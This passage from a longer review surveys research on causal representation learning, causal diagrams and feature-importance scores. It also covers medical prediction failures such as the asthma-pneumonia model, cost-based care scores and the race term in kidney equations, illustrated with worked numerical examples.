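Even given these findings, the contrastive method performed poorly on real images from the light tunnel. The tunnel's inputs affected one another, which tends to raise the correlation score, so the method's 0.285 is probably not an underestimate. Its 0.891 on simulated images is less reliable and may overstate the method's performance under ideal conditions.

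Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose testing for mixing directly. To check a "severity" number, an auditor would test whether it still varies with exposure among equally ill patients. If it does, the number contains information about exposure that severity can't explain. This kind of test is run for every learned number and every cause, and their score, T-MEX, counts the results that disagree with what the method was supposed to achieve.

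One test of T-MEX used a simulated problem in which an analyst needs to adjust for a hidden confounder. A well-trained representation of the confounder had an R² of 0.998 for it, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for two other variables, because those variables were related to the confounder. When the researchers mixed the other two variables into the representation, its R² for the confounder was still 0.94. But the average T-MEX count rose from 0.12 to 2, and representations with higher counts gave more biased estimates of the treatment's effect.

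The test needs the true causes for at least a sample of cases, so a hospital can't use it to check a learned variable it can't measure. Yao and colleagues also point out that a representation may be good enough for one causal question and not for another. If a learned severity number stretches the true scale, an analyst can still use it to compare patients who are equally ill. But if severity is the outcome, the analyst will get the wrong size for a treatment's effect.

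### Recovering the joints of a robot arm

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, had more success with a simulated robot arm. They trained a network to recover the angles of six joints from images taken by two virtual cameras, without giving it any of the angles during training. For each joint, they generated two sets of images that differed only in how they had chosen that joint's angle. This satisfied the assumptions of a theorem that guarantees separate variables.

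They compared their network with RoboPEPP, a system that learns joint angles from labelled images. The errors below are averages over the six joints, in squared radians:

| System | Labels used in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal representation | None | 0.105 |
| RoboPEPP | 1% of the data | 0.153 |
| RoboPEPP | 5% of the data | 0.081 |
| RoboPEPP | All of the data | 0.006 |

Acartürk and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels (about 6,500 labelled poses), although their average is somewhat worse. The typical error was about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 degrees for the worst. They also used 1,000 separate samples to put each learned number on the right scale. Even so, the method succeeded in recovering causes one by one, and it could save a lot of work where labels are expensive.

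The researchers then made the task more realistic by using continuous videos. Each set of videos mainly moved one joint, but the others could move too. The network could also use more learned numbers than there were joints. Under these conditions, they aimed only to concentrate the information about the joints in a chosen block of numbers. With 32 learned numbers, ordinary training gave that block an R² of 0.23, and adding their causal penalty raised it to 0.61. The R² for all 32 numbers fell from 0.77 to 0.67, so some information about the joints was lost. An auditor would know which block to examine for information about the joints, but not which number in it represented a particular joint, such as the elbow.

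A simulated arm doesn't have the camera noise that seems to have made the contrastive method fail in the light tunnel, so a test with real cameras would be a useful next step. A robot is also unusually well suited to this approach because its operators can move its joints at will.

### Accurate classifiers and wrong treatment effects

A researcher who only wants to estimate one treatment's effect may not need to recover every cause. In a randomized experiment, a model might only need to recognise the outcome in a video so that the researcher could compare the two groups. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* that even this can go badly wrong.

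Researchers applied one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, to an ant and filmed whether two other ants from its colony groomed it. People labelled the grooming in 44 ten-minute videos. The researchers then trained 6,480 models on some of these labels and used each model's predictions to estimate how the type of particle affected grooming. They checked these estimates against the one calculated from the human labels.

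Some estimates were off by as much as 50% in either direction, even among models whose balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to frames with and without grooming, was above 95%. For example, suppose grooming occurs in 30% of frames with one particle and 20% with the other, with equal numbers of frames for each. The true effect is 10 percentage points. A model that misses some grooming in the first group and wrongly detects some in the second might give rates of 27.5% and 22.5%. It would classify 97.5% of frames correctly, with a balanced accuracy of about 97%, but would estimate the effect at 5 percentage points, half its true size.

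In general, if a model mislabels a share ε of the frames, and the smaller treatment group contains a share p of all frames, the estimated effect can be off by up to ε/p. In the example this is 0.025/0.5, or 5 percentage points. The errors cancel out if the model overestimates or underestimates grooming by the same amount in both groups, so accuracy alone can't show whether the estimate is good.

Rounding predictions to "yes" or "no" also made the estimates worse on average. Suppose a model correctly gives every frame a 40% chance of grooming with one particle and a 20% chance with the other. Averaging these chances gives the correct difference of 20 percentage points. If the analyst rounds them first, every frame becomes a "no" and the estimated effect is zero.

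Choosing the model with the smallest error in the estimated effect on the validation data, instead of the one with the best validation accuracy, helped somewhat. In the most realistic setting, where people had labelled only a few videos from the same part of the experiment, this reduced the underestimate of the effect from 18% to 11%.

The problem here came from using ordinary predictors to answer a causal question. Cadei and colleagues had considered causal representation learning, but found that existing methods didn't fit the experiment. Some required intervening on the grooming itself, and others needed pairs of frames chosen according to the ants' behaviour, which the model was supposed to identify.

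Some of the same researchers later got a valid answer from these videos without using their human labels. For *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* (2025), Cadei, Demirel and colleagues filmed and labelled a second ant experiment, with different treatments and lower-quality recordings. They trained a model on that experiment and applied it to the original videos. They say the result was the first valid causal estimate from a scientific experiment with such complex recordings and no human labels.

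Their method is designed to stop the model from using clues about the experiment itself. For instance, pen marks on the floor might let a model recognise a dish in which the ants rarely groomed. It could then learn to expect little grooming wherever it saw those marks, even after the researchers had changed the treatment there. To prevent this, they require that

φ(X) ⊥ (T, W), given Y

where φ(X) is the representation of a frame, T is the treatment, W contains the experimental settings that matter for the estimate, and Y is the behaviour. This is the anti-causal requirement from the example of the two clinics, with the treatment and settings in place of the clinic. The researchers approximate it by giving some training frames more weight than others, so that grooming no longer goes along with particular settings.

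This success on a real system matters as much as the failures in the light tunnel. A hospital might use the same approach to read outcomes from scans in a randomized trial, provided that doctors would label the scans by the same rules in both the old and the new trial. The hospital could confirm this only by labelling some of the new trial's scans. As with other invariant features, the individual numbers needn't mean anything, so the method helps more with estimating effects than with transparency.

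Yao and colleagues used the original ant videos to test T-MEX on 2,400 models. They considered only models with an accuracy above 80%. On average, those that passed had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those that failed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0047). T-MEX could therefore help researchers reject an accurate classifier that would give a misleading estimate of the effect.

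### Predicting from causes in new populations

Another hope is that a model using only causes will keep working when the population changes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using tables of named variables, so no learned representation was involved. They listed which variables were causes of the outcome, then compared models restricted to those variables with models that could use all of them. In all 16 prediction tasks, the models that could use all the variables were more accurate in both the original and the new population.

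In the example of the two clinics, a cough is an effect of the disease, so a model restricted to causes couldn't use it. But the disease makes patients cough equally often at both clinics, and a model that diagnoses it whenever a patient coughs is right for 85% of patients at clinic A and 89% at clinic B. Removing the cough would discard a clue that is useful at both clinics.

Restricting a model to causes helps more if the relation between the disease and its effects changes. If a cold were going round at clinic B, so that 60% of healthy patients coughed instead of 10%, the same model would be right for only 44% of patients there. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore don't rule out that models restricted to causes sometimes transfer better, but a bank or hospital shouldn't assume that they will.

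*When Shift Happens* (2025), which cites their work, has the subtitle "Confounding Is to Blame". A hidden confounder could explain why models that use only causes do poorly. In the imaginary hospital, the second treatment is a cause of the outcome, but a model that used only treatment would overestimate deaths in the younger group because fewer of those patients are severely ill. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity but had a blood test that reflected it accurately, adding the test result to the model would correct the predictions in both groups, even though the result doesn't cause death.

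Researchers may still want a model that uses causes, even if it predicts less well. A later revision of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used data sets from Nastl and Hardt to test a method that builds simple rules and tries to base them on causes. As the models grew larger, the method generally kept finding more of the listed causes, while an ordinary version could stop finding new ones. The paper relates its results to a 2022 finding by Hardt and Kim that using only causes reduces accuracy, and describes this as a trade-off between understanding and predicting.

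## Experiments on whether people audit and decide better with causal models

A model that loses some accuracy could still be worth using if it helped people find more of its faults or make better decisions. So far, researchers have used only simulated users to test a causal model that users can correct. Experiments with real people have instead used simple diagrams based on published advice.

### Correcting a model's concepts

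Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, started from the concept bottleneck model, in which every named concept feeds straight into the prediction and none affects another. Dominici and colleagues let the concepts affect one another. Their model learns from images labelled with the concepts, and works in four steps:

1. A network turns the image into two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent".
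2. It estimates the probability p that the concept is present and blends the lists: p × (present list) + (1 − p) × (absent list).
3. A table of learned weights determines which concepts feed into which others. Training drops weak links and penalizes loops, so the arrows form a graph without circles.
4. To make a prediction, the model reads the concepts at the top of the graph from the image, computes each of the others from the concepts that point to it, and continues down to the final answer.

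Suppose the imaginary hospital had such a model, with the graph infection → fluid in the lungs → risk of death. If the model missed an infection, it would probably miss the fluid too and underestimate the risk. If a doctor then set "infection" to "present", the model would update its predictions for both the fluid and the risk. In a concept bottleneck model, the doctor would also have to correct the fluid prediction.

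Dominici and colleagues compared their model with an opaque network on four data sets: synthetic tabular data, drawn shapes, celebrity faces and small photographs. Their model was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points less accurate across the concepts and the final answer combined. They describe this as matching the opaque network, though the gap was more than one percentage point on three of the data sets.

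On the celebrity faces, correcting seven concepts raised accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 points. Bottleneck models improved by a similar amount only when all of their concepts were corrected.

The researchers simulated all of these corrections. They degraded the inputs so that the models made mistakes, then replaced wrong concepts with the true labels from the data set, starting with those with the most concepts below them in the graph. No person had to notice which concept was wrong or know the right value. A doctor's mistaken correction would spread through the graph just as a good one does.

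### Blocking a path

An auditor can also use the graph to check fairness, for example whether a model's decision depends on gender. If no chain of arrows leads from gender to the decision, changing the gender concept can't change the decision. If there is a chain, the auditor can block it by fixing the values of the concepts that gender points to, then change gender and check whether the decision still changes.

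Dominici and colleagues ran this kind of check on pairs of connected concepts and measured how much of the first concept's effect on the final answer remained after blocking. In their model, 0% remained on all four data sets, compared with 98–100% in ordinary bottleneck models.

The zero follows from the design, because fixing a concept deletes the arrows into it. The bottleneck models had no such arrows to delete, so the comparison was bound to favour the graph. On the celebrity faces, when the model had learned its own graph, the average effect before blocking was only 0.04 percentage points, so there was also hardly anything to block.

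A more serious problem is that information can bypass the named concepts. When an auditor sets a concept to "present", the model uses the "present" list, which the network computed from the image. The list can therefore carry traces of gender or scanner type. Marconato and colleagues warned about this concept leakage.

A test by Dominici and colleagues suggests that such leakage is substantial. When they removed 90% of the relevant concepts from a synthetic data set, their model's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while an ordinary bottleneck model's fell. They attribute this accuracy to the lists. To be that accurate with so few concepts, the model must have been using information that the remaining names didn't describe. An auditor at the hospital could block "scanner type", see an effect of zero, and approve a model that still responds to the scanner.

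### Arrows that describe the model

Dominici and colleagues say that their graph shows how the model reaches its predictions, which may differ from how the world works. For example, a model could infer smoking from lung cancer and then predict heart attacks from smoking. An arrow from cancer to smoking in its graph would correctly describe the model.

When the model for celebrity faces learned its own graph, an arrow ran from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". When a separate algorithm supplied the graph, the arrow ran the other way. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.2% and 78.4%. The researchers also used a model to predict what would change if a particular woman wore lipstick, and it predicted that she would become attractive and have heavy makeup. This prediction is useful for understanding the model, but in reality putting on lipstick doesn't cause someone to have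 heavy makeup.

The model could answer correctly even when its causal graph was wrong. The researchers generated images of shapes using a rule that a heart on the right was always large, so shape affected size. The learned graph had the arrow backwards, from size to shape, but the model was 99.4% accurate.

People or another program supplied the concepts, so these causal models are built on given variables. Dominici and colleagues accept that retraining can produce a different graph, and suggest comparing several models and choosing one with the desired properties. This makes sense for an auditor checking whether a model infers income from gender, but a doctor who used the graph's arrows to choose a treatment would be misreading them.

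### Correct diagrams and worse decisions

Even an accurate causal diagram may not help the person who reads it. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How causal information affects decisions*, which reports four online experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, 1,718 people advised a fictional student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. They chose from four options, and "maintain a healthy diet" counted as correct. Some saw only the question, some also saw a causal diagram of what affects weight, and some read the same information as text.

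Without the extra information, 88.8% of participants chose correctly, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high without the extra information as with the diagram.

In the second experiment, 582 people answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could keep it under control when meeting friends at a fast-food restaurant. Here the diagram helped people who didn't have diabetes. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants, and a fourth added a question about making retirement savings less risky.

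| Question and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people without it, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% (diagram or text) |

The figures for people with type 2 diabetes come from only 23 participants, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The fourth experiment used a different diabetes question. All of the participants with type 2 diabetes who were given no causal information answered it correctly, compared with 41.7% of those who were given it. The difference was statistically significant, but only 19 participants had type 2 diabetes, and Zheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The results for weight and savings are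 much more reliable.

Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question.

Participants could read the diagrams. In the fourth experiment, they also answered questions about invented systems, such as robots that make music when they see certain colours, and got 81.0% right with a diagram. Experienced people don't seem to have ignored the diagrams, because they spent as long on the questions as everyone else. Zheng and colleagues think the difficulty is combining a diagram with what people already believe.

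Part of the effect may come from the questions. The most common wrong answer about weight was a 30-minute walk every weekend, and its share rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with the diagram. The arrows had plus and minus signs, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a reader could easily overestimate the effect of one short walk. If that happened, diagrams that showed the size of each effect might do less harm. The savings question suggests that the problem extends beyond one badly worded option, but three or four questions are a small sample of the decisions people make.

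In the weight experiment, participants who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than those who said it hadn't. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they liked a model's explanations would likewise learn little about whether the explanations improved their decisions.

### Simpler diagrams

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) summarize their group's later work on diagrams, reporting that narrowly targeted information can improve decisions and that extra information makes them worse. In one experiment from that work, 300 people answered questions on twelve topics, including saving money, buying a house and childhood obesity. They got 59.0% right without a diagram, 60.4% with a full diagram of twelve variables, and 72.5% with a small diagram that contained only the path to the correct answer.

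Highlighting that path in the full diagram worked about as well. But when the researchers added two variables and two arrows to the small diagrams, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.3% and was no longer reliably better than with no diagram. The additions were true, and some even ruled out a wrong answer.

This remedy is hard to use in an audit. To draw the small diagrams, the researchers had to know the question and the right answer, so the diagrams partly revealed the answer. An auditor is looking for a fault that nobody has found yet, so no one can tell in advance which arrows to leave out.

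Showing people only part of a causal diagram can also change their choices. In another of the group's experiments, some people saw only a chain in which food advertisements affect diet and diet affects weight. They were less likely to choose diet, the direct cause, and more likely to choose the advertisements than people who saw the full diagram or no diagram.

In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022) found that people trusted a causal model less when it lacked information they expected to see, but more when it lacked information they didn't expect. They describe a tension between the information people want and the information they can use. An experienced doctor expects to see more information than a novice does, and so might reject the diagram that would be easiest to use.

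### How beliefs get in the way

In a 2025 study, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues asked 337 people to explain their choices. Each person answered four questions on weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and each question was randomly paired with a diagram, a text or no extra information. Accuracy was 61.6% with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

The participants' written explanations included many claims that weren't in the diagrams. One person called a healthy diet the hardest change to make, while another called it one of the easier ones. Someone else, asked how a man with high blood pressure could reduce his risk of diabetes, rejected the correct answer, medication, because they thought people take too much of it.

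Without causal information, people who mentioned their prior knowledge, their experience or how practical an option was tended to choose correctly. With a diagram, those kinds of reasoning were no longer associated with better answers, and people who relied only on the information in the diagram did better. Among those who read the text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, and people whose beliefs didn't match it at all did better. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that a partial match is the hardest case because the reader has to reconcile two accounts instead of choosing one.

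This is plausible but tentative. The study was exploratory, and people may have thought of their reasons after choosing. The researchers also didn't check whether participants' beliefs were true, which matters for an audit. On Zheng and colleagues' savings question, people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge did better overall, but people who merely had experience with retirement plans did not. A doctor with accurate knowledge may therefore cope with a diagram better than someone who is only familiar with the subject.

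In all of these experiments the causal models used given variables, and the diagrams followed accepted advice. The mistakes arose when people applied them.

### Important features and causes

Most people who inspect a model today see feature-importance scores, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction, rather than a causal diagram. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two such tools. One, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The other builds generalized additive models, which predict by adding up a separate contribution from each input.

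*Interpreting Interpretability* observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 to see whether interpretability tools helped them uncover common problems in building and evaluating models. Jude (2020), in a summary with the same title, gives the main result as a tendency to trust the tools too much. The participants build models for a living, so technical training evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

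In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. The novices used such tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. Interviews with 23 people can't show whether the experts' caution leads to fewer mistakes.

Neither study set out to measure how often users mistake an importance score for a cause, so there is less evidence that people make this mistake than that they trust the tools too much. But it is easy to show that the mistake could badly mislead anyone who made it.

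A SHAP score is an input's share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Take a model that predicts death in the imaginary hospital from the first drug alone. It predicts a risk of 33% for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones, and the average is 25.5%. The drug is the only input, so for a treated patient its score is the whole difference:

33 − 25.5 = +7.5 points

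This correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to read an ordinary predictor causally. Giving everyone the drug would reduce deaths from 30% to 22.5%, so the drug's true average effect is −7.5 points. The score happens to be the same size but has the opposite sign.

A score can also hide a real cause. If the drug works only through the bacterial count, a model that already has the count may give the drug a score of zero even though it saves lives. Scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions. If a doctor's and a nurse's severity ratings always agree, one model could use only the doctor's rating and another only the nurse's. Their predictions would be identical for every patient, but their scores could rank the two ratings in opposite order. Changing either rating in the record would not improve any patient's health.

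Dominici and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts heart attacks from age and income. The model's graph has an arrow from income to heart attacks, but in their example income has no direct effect on heart attacks in the real world. A lender could make a similar mistake by turning importance scores into advice for rejected borrowers.

The scores are still useful for questions about the model, even when the features they highlight don't cause illness. If an X-ray network gives a high score to a marker in the corner of the image, an auditor has good reason to suspect that the network is detecting which scanner was used.

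### Trained auditors, real stakes and learned variables

The people who saw causal diagrams in these experiments were members of the public, who earned a few dollars for choosing among a handful of options for a fictional person. Nobody's health or savings depended on the answer. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues expect people to reason similarly in real life because the decisions were realistic, but they haven't tested this. An auditor would have more training and time, and could run the model on new cases instead of only looking at a diagram. The hospital evidence includes a study of trained readers, clinicians who used a system called GITO.

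The variables in the diagrams also had familiar names, such as diet or stress. A learned latent variable might have no familiar name, or a misleading one. People who struggle to combine a correct diagram with their own beliefs would probably find it even harder to notice that a number labelled "infection" also measures the scanner's exposure. The label might match their beliefs and give them no reason to check.

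Researchers could directly test whether causal models help people audit by training several X-ray models, some with a known fault, such as relying on which scanner took the image. One group of radiologists would inspect learned causal variables, another would get importance scores, and a third would see only the predictions but could change the inputs. The researchers would record how many faults each group found, how long it took, and how often it reported a fault in a sound model. They should also mislabel some of the learned variables, because a real auditor would be least likely to catch that mistake.

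## Evidence from hospital records and medical images

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States found a dangerous fault in several pneumonia models because one of the models was easy to read. Most of the hospital cases, including this one, involve ordinary predictors with named variables, and errors arise when people treat a prediction as a description of causes. Tests of learned causal representations on real patients' records are fewer and more recent.

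### Why asthma looked protective

The pneumonia project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of patient data. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another model consisted of if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

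That was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die under their usual care. A model trained on these records would rank asthmatics among the safest patients, and a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would send them home first. The 5% death rate holds only as long as asthmatics keep getting intensive care.

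The mistake would have been to treat the associations in an ordinary predictor as causes. The harm that doctors feared never happened, because the team decided that the neural networks were too risky to try on patients and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but changing one weight fixed it. The team could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without the asthma variable, but they worried about faults that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia.

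Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. This kind of model is more flexible but still readable, with a curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A doctor who notices such a curve can delete or redraw it.

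This correction depends on someone noticing the problem. Asthma is an easy case because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The same model predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, probably because doctors seldom order that test for people who look healthy. A doctor could easily miss this pattern, and it would no longer be a reliable guide to risk if the hospital changed its rules on testing.

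Deleting the asthma curve also makes the model ignore asthma, although asthmatics sent home would be at higher risk than average. The records contain few such patients, so the correct risk value has to come from another source. If the hospital deleted the variable and retrained the model, the model might use wheezing as a proxy for asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves can change when someone adds or removes a correlated variable, and that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally.

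In his talk slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers. They want to know what will happen to patients under normal care, and asthmatics do survive more often. The same model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home, its records would probably have revealed the mistake, because many more of these patients would have died than the model predicted. The lung cancer model described earlier is more dangerous because acting on its predictions helps make them come true.

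Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 65 of the second would live for another year. Without it, only 20 of the first group and 60 of the second would. Doctors have been treating everyone, so a model trained on their records correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 65%. The hospital then decides to give radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%.

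| | Before the new rule | After the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The rule causes 20 deaths, yet the model's AUC rises, because withholding treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours makes tumour growth a better predictor of who survives. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

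Comparing predicted with observed survival would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40% for a group in which 20% now survive. But a common response is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new version would predict 20%, match the records, and give doctors even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens. As with asthma, the mistake is reading an ordinary predictor causally. The remedy is prediction under intervention. In the example, it would show that treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival for fast-growing tumours and 5 for slow-growing ones, so the hospital's rule favours the patients who benefit less. The hospital could also test the rule before adopting it, by giving the model to a randomly chosen half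 of its doctors and comparing their patients' survival with that of the other doctors' patients.

### Using cost to measure need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

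The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and bias among doctors.

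Cost depends on both illness and access to care, which makes it a collider, like admission to intensive care in the earlier example. Among patients with the same cost, those with worse access tend to be sicker. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have disadvantaged Black patients.

Here too, people interpreted an ordinary predictive model causally. More transparency might not have helped, because every weight could have been correct for predicting costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

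The study measured one harm directly: sicker Black patients got the same priority as healthier White ones. It did not measure how many people became ill or died as a result. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance.

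A more realistic correction is to train the model to predict something closer to need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% of its top-scoring patients were Black, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on cost. They also compared the patients who had actually joined the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other rules would have chosen:

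| How patients enter the programme | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

Doctors could see more of a patient's record than just the score, but their choices were barely different from a random draw among patients with similar scores. Hospitals probably can't rely on human review to catch this kind of bias.

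Changing the prediction target leaves in place another causal assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding those who would benefit most requires estimating treatment effects. Someone with six advanced illnesses may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two that are just getting out of control.

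*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returned to this case to study how the choice of inputs also affects which patients a programme finds. Living far from a clinic, for example, might reduce a patient's costs without reducing their illness. Adding distance to the model would then improve its cost predictions but make it worse at finding sick people.

Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. The same review cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The measurements do have that limit, but Obermeyer and colleagues present the algorithm as typical of the industry. They point out that an actuarial society judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted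 cost.

In 2026, the hospitals that buy the software still have to do much of the work of finding such faults. Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist offers hospital leaders model contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a product before they buy it. Such an audit would catch the cost problem only if it compared scores with patients' health, as the 2019 study did.

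### The race term in kidney tests

The care-management score was biased even though it left out race. The standard equations for kidney function included race for decades. They use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. The equations therefore raised the estimate for every Black patient, and one widely used version, from 2009, multiplied it by 1.159.

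US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a Black and a White patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the equation gives the White patient an estimate of 18, it gives the Black patient 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. The Black patient therefore can't start building up waiting time until their kidneys get worse.

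The equations used race as a proxy for muscle, or for whatever else had raised creatinine in those studies. People then mistook an average difference between groups for a biological fact about each patient, again treating an ordinary predictor as a cause. The equations stayed in use for decades, even though they were short enough for any doctor to check by hand. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*, the researchers who added race meant to improve diagnosis for Black patients but achieved the opposite.

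The National Kidney Foundation's *On the Path to KIDNEY EQUITY FOR ALL™* reports that the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their listing for transplants. Interwell Health's *Changes Underway May Shorten Black Americans Wait Time for a Kidney Transplant*, a company summary, cites a Boston study that recalculated the results of 2,225 Black patients without the race term. About 3.1% of them would have moved up the waiting list. A small percentage is expected because most patients with kidney disease are far from needing a transplant.

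In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from the equation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, voted in 2022 to stop the use of race in it. A 2023 policy then required every transplant centre to review its list and request extra waiting time for Black candidates who had already lost time because the equation included race (HCPLive, 2026).

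The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* reports that a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that more Black patients received transplants because of the policy change. This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the asthma or cost cases offer, because it concerns treatment that patients received. Some of the increase may come from the restored waiting time rather than the new equation.

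Removing race from the equation doesn't explain why creatinine differed in the original studies. If muscle mass was part of the reason, a better equation would include it, or use a blood marker that depends on it less, such as cystatin C. Otherwise the equation will still be wrong for people of any race with unusually high or low muscle mass.

Other tools have used race in similar ways. The National Kidney Foundation also campaigned to remove race from an index that gave worse ratings to kidneys from deceased African American donors. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Runquist's materials include criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model, which implies that removing them isn't always right.

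### Biased collections of medical images

For medical images, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) concludes that no method for reducing or measuring bias works for every cause of bias in a data set. The paper divides these causes into differences in how common a disease is, how it looks, and how doctors label it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two groups of patients, and its doctors have labelled 200 people in group A and 100 in group B as ill. The same numbers could have different causes. Group B may be healthier, perhaps because its members are younger, or both groups may have 200 ill people and the doctors missed half of those in group B.

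A developer who sees the gap might adjust the model to flag 200 people in each group. If group B is healthier, at least 100 of those flagged will be false alarms, but if the doctors missed half the illnesses, the adjustment could find people who need treatment. Checking the model against the hospital's labels won't show which is true, because a model that copied all the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score.

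A disease may also look different in the two groups. For instance, dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Preventing the model from using tissue density could make its results worse, because it needs that information to interpret the image. It would be better to collect more images of dense tissue or use another kind of scan.

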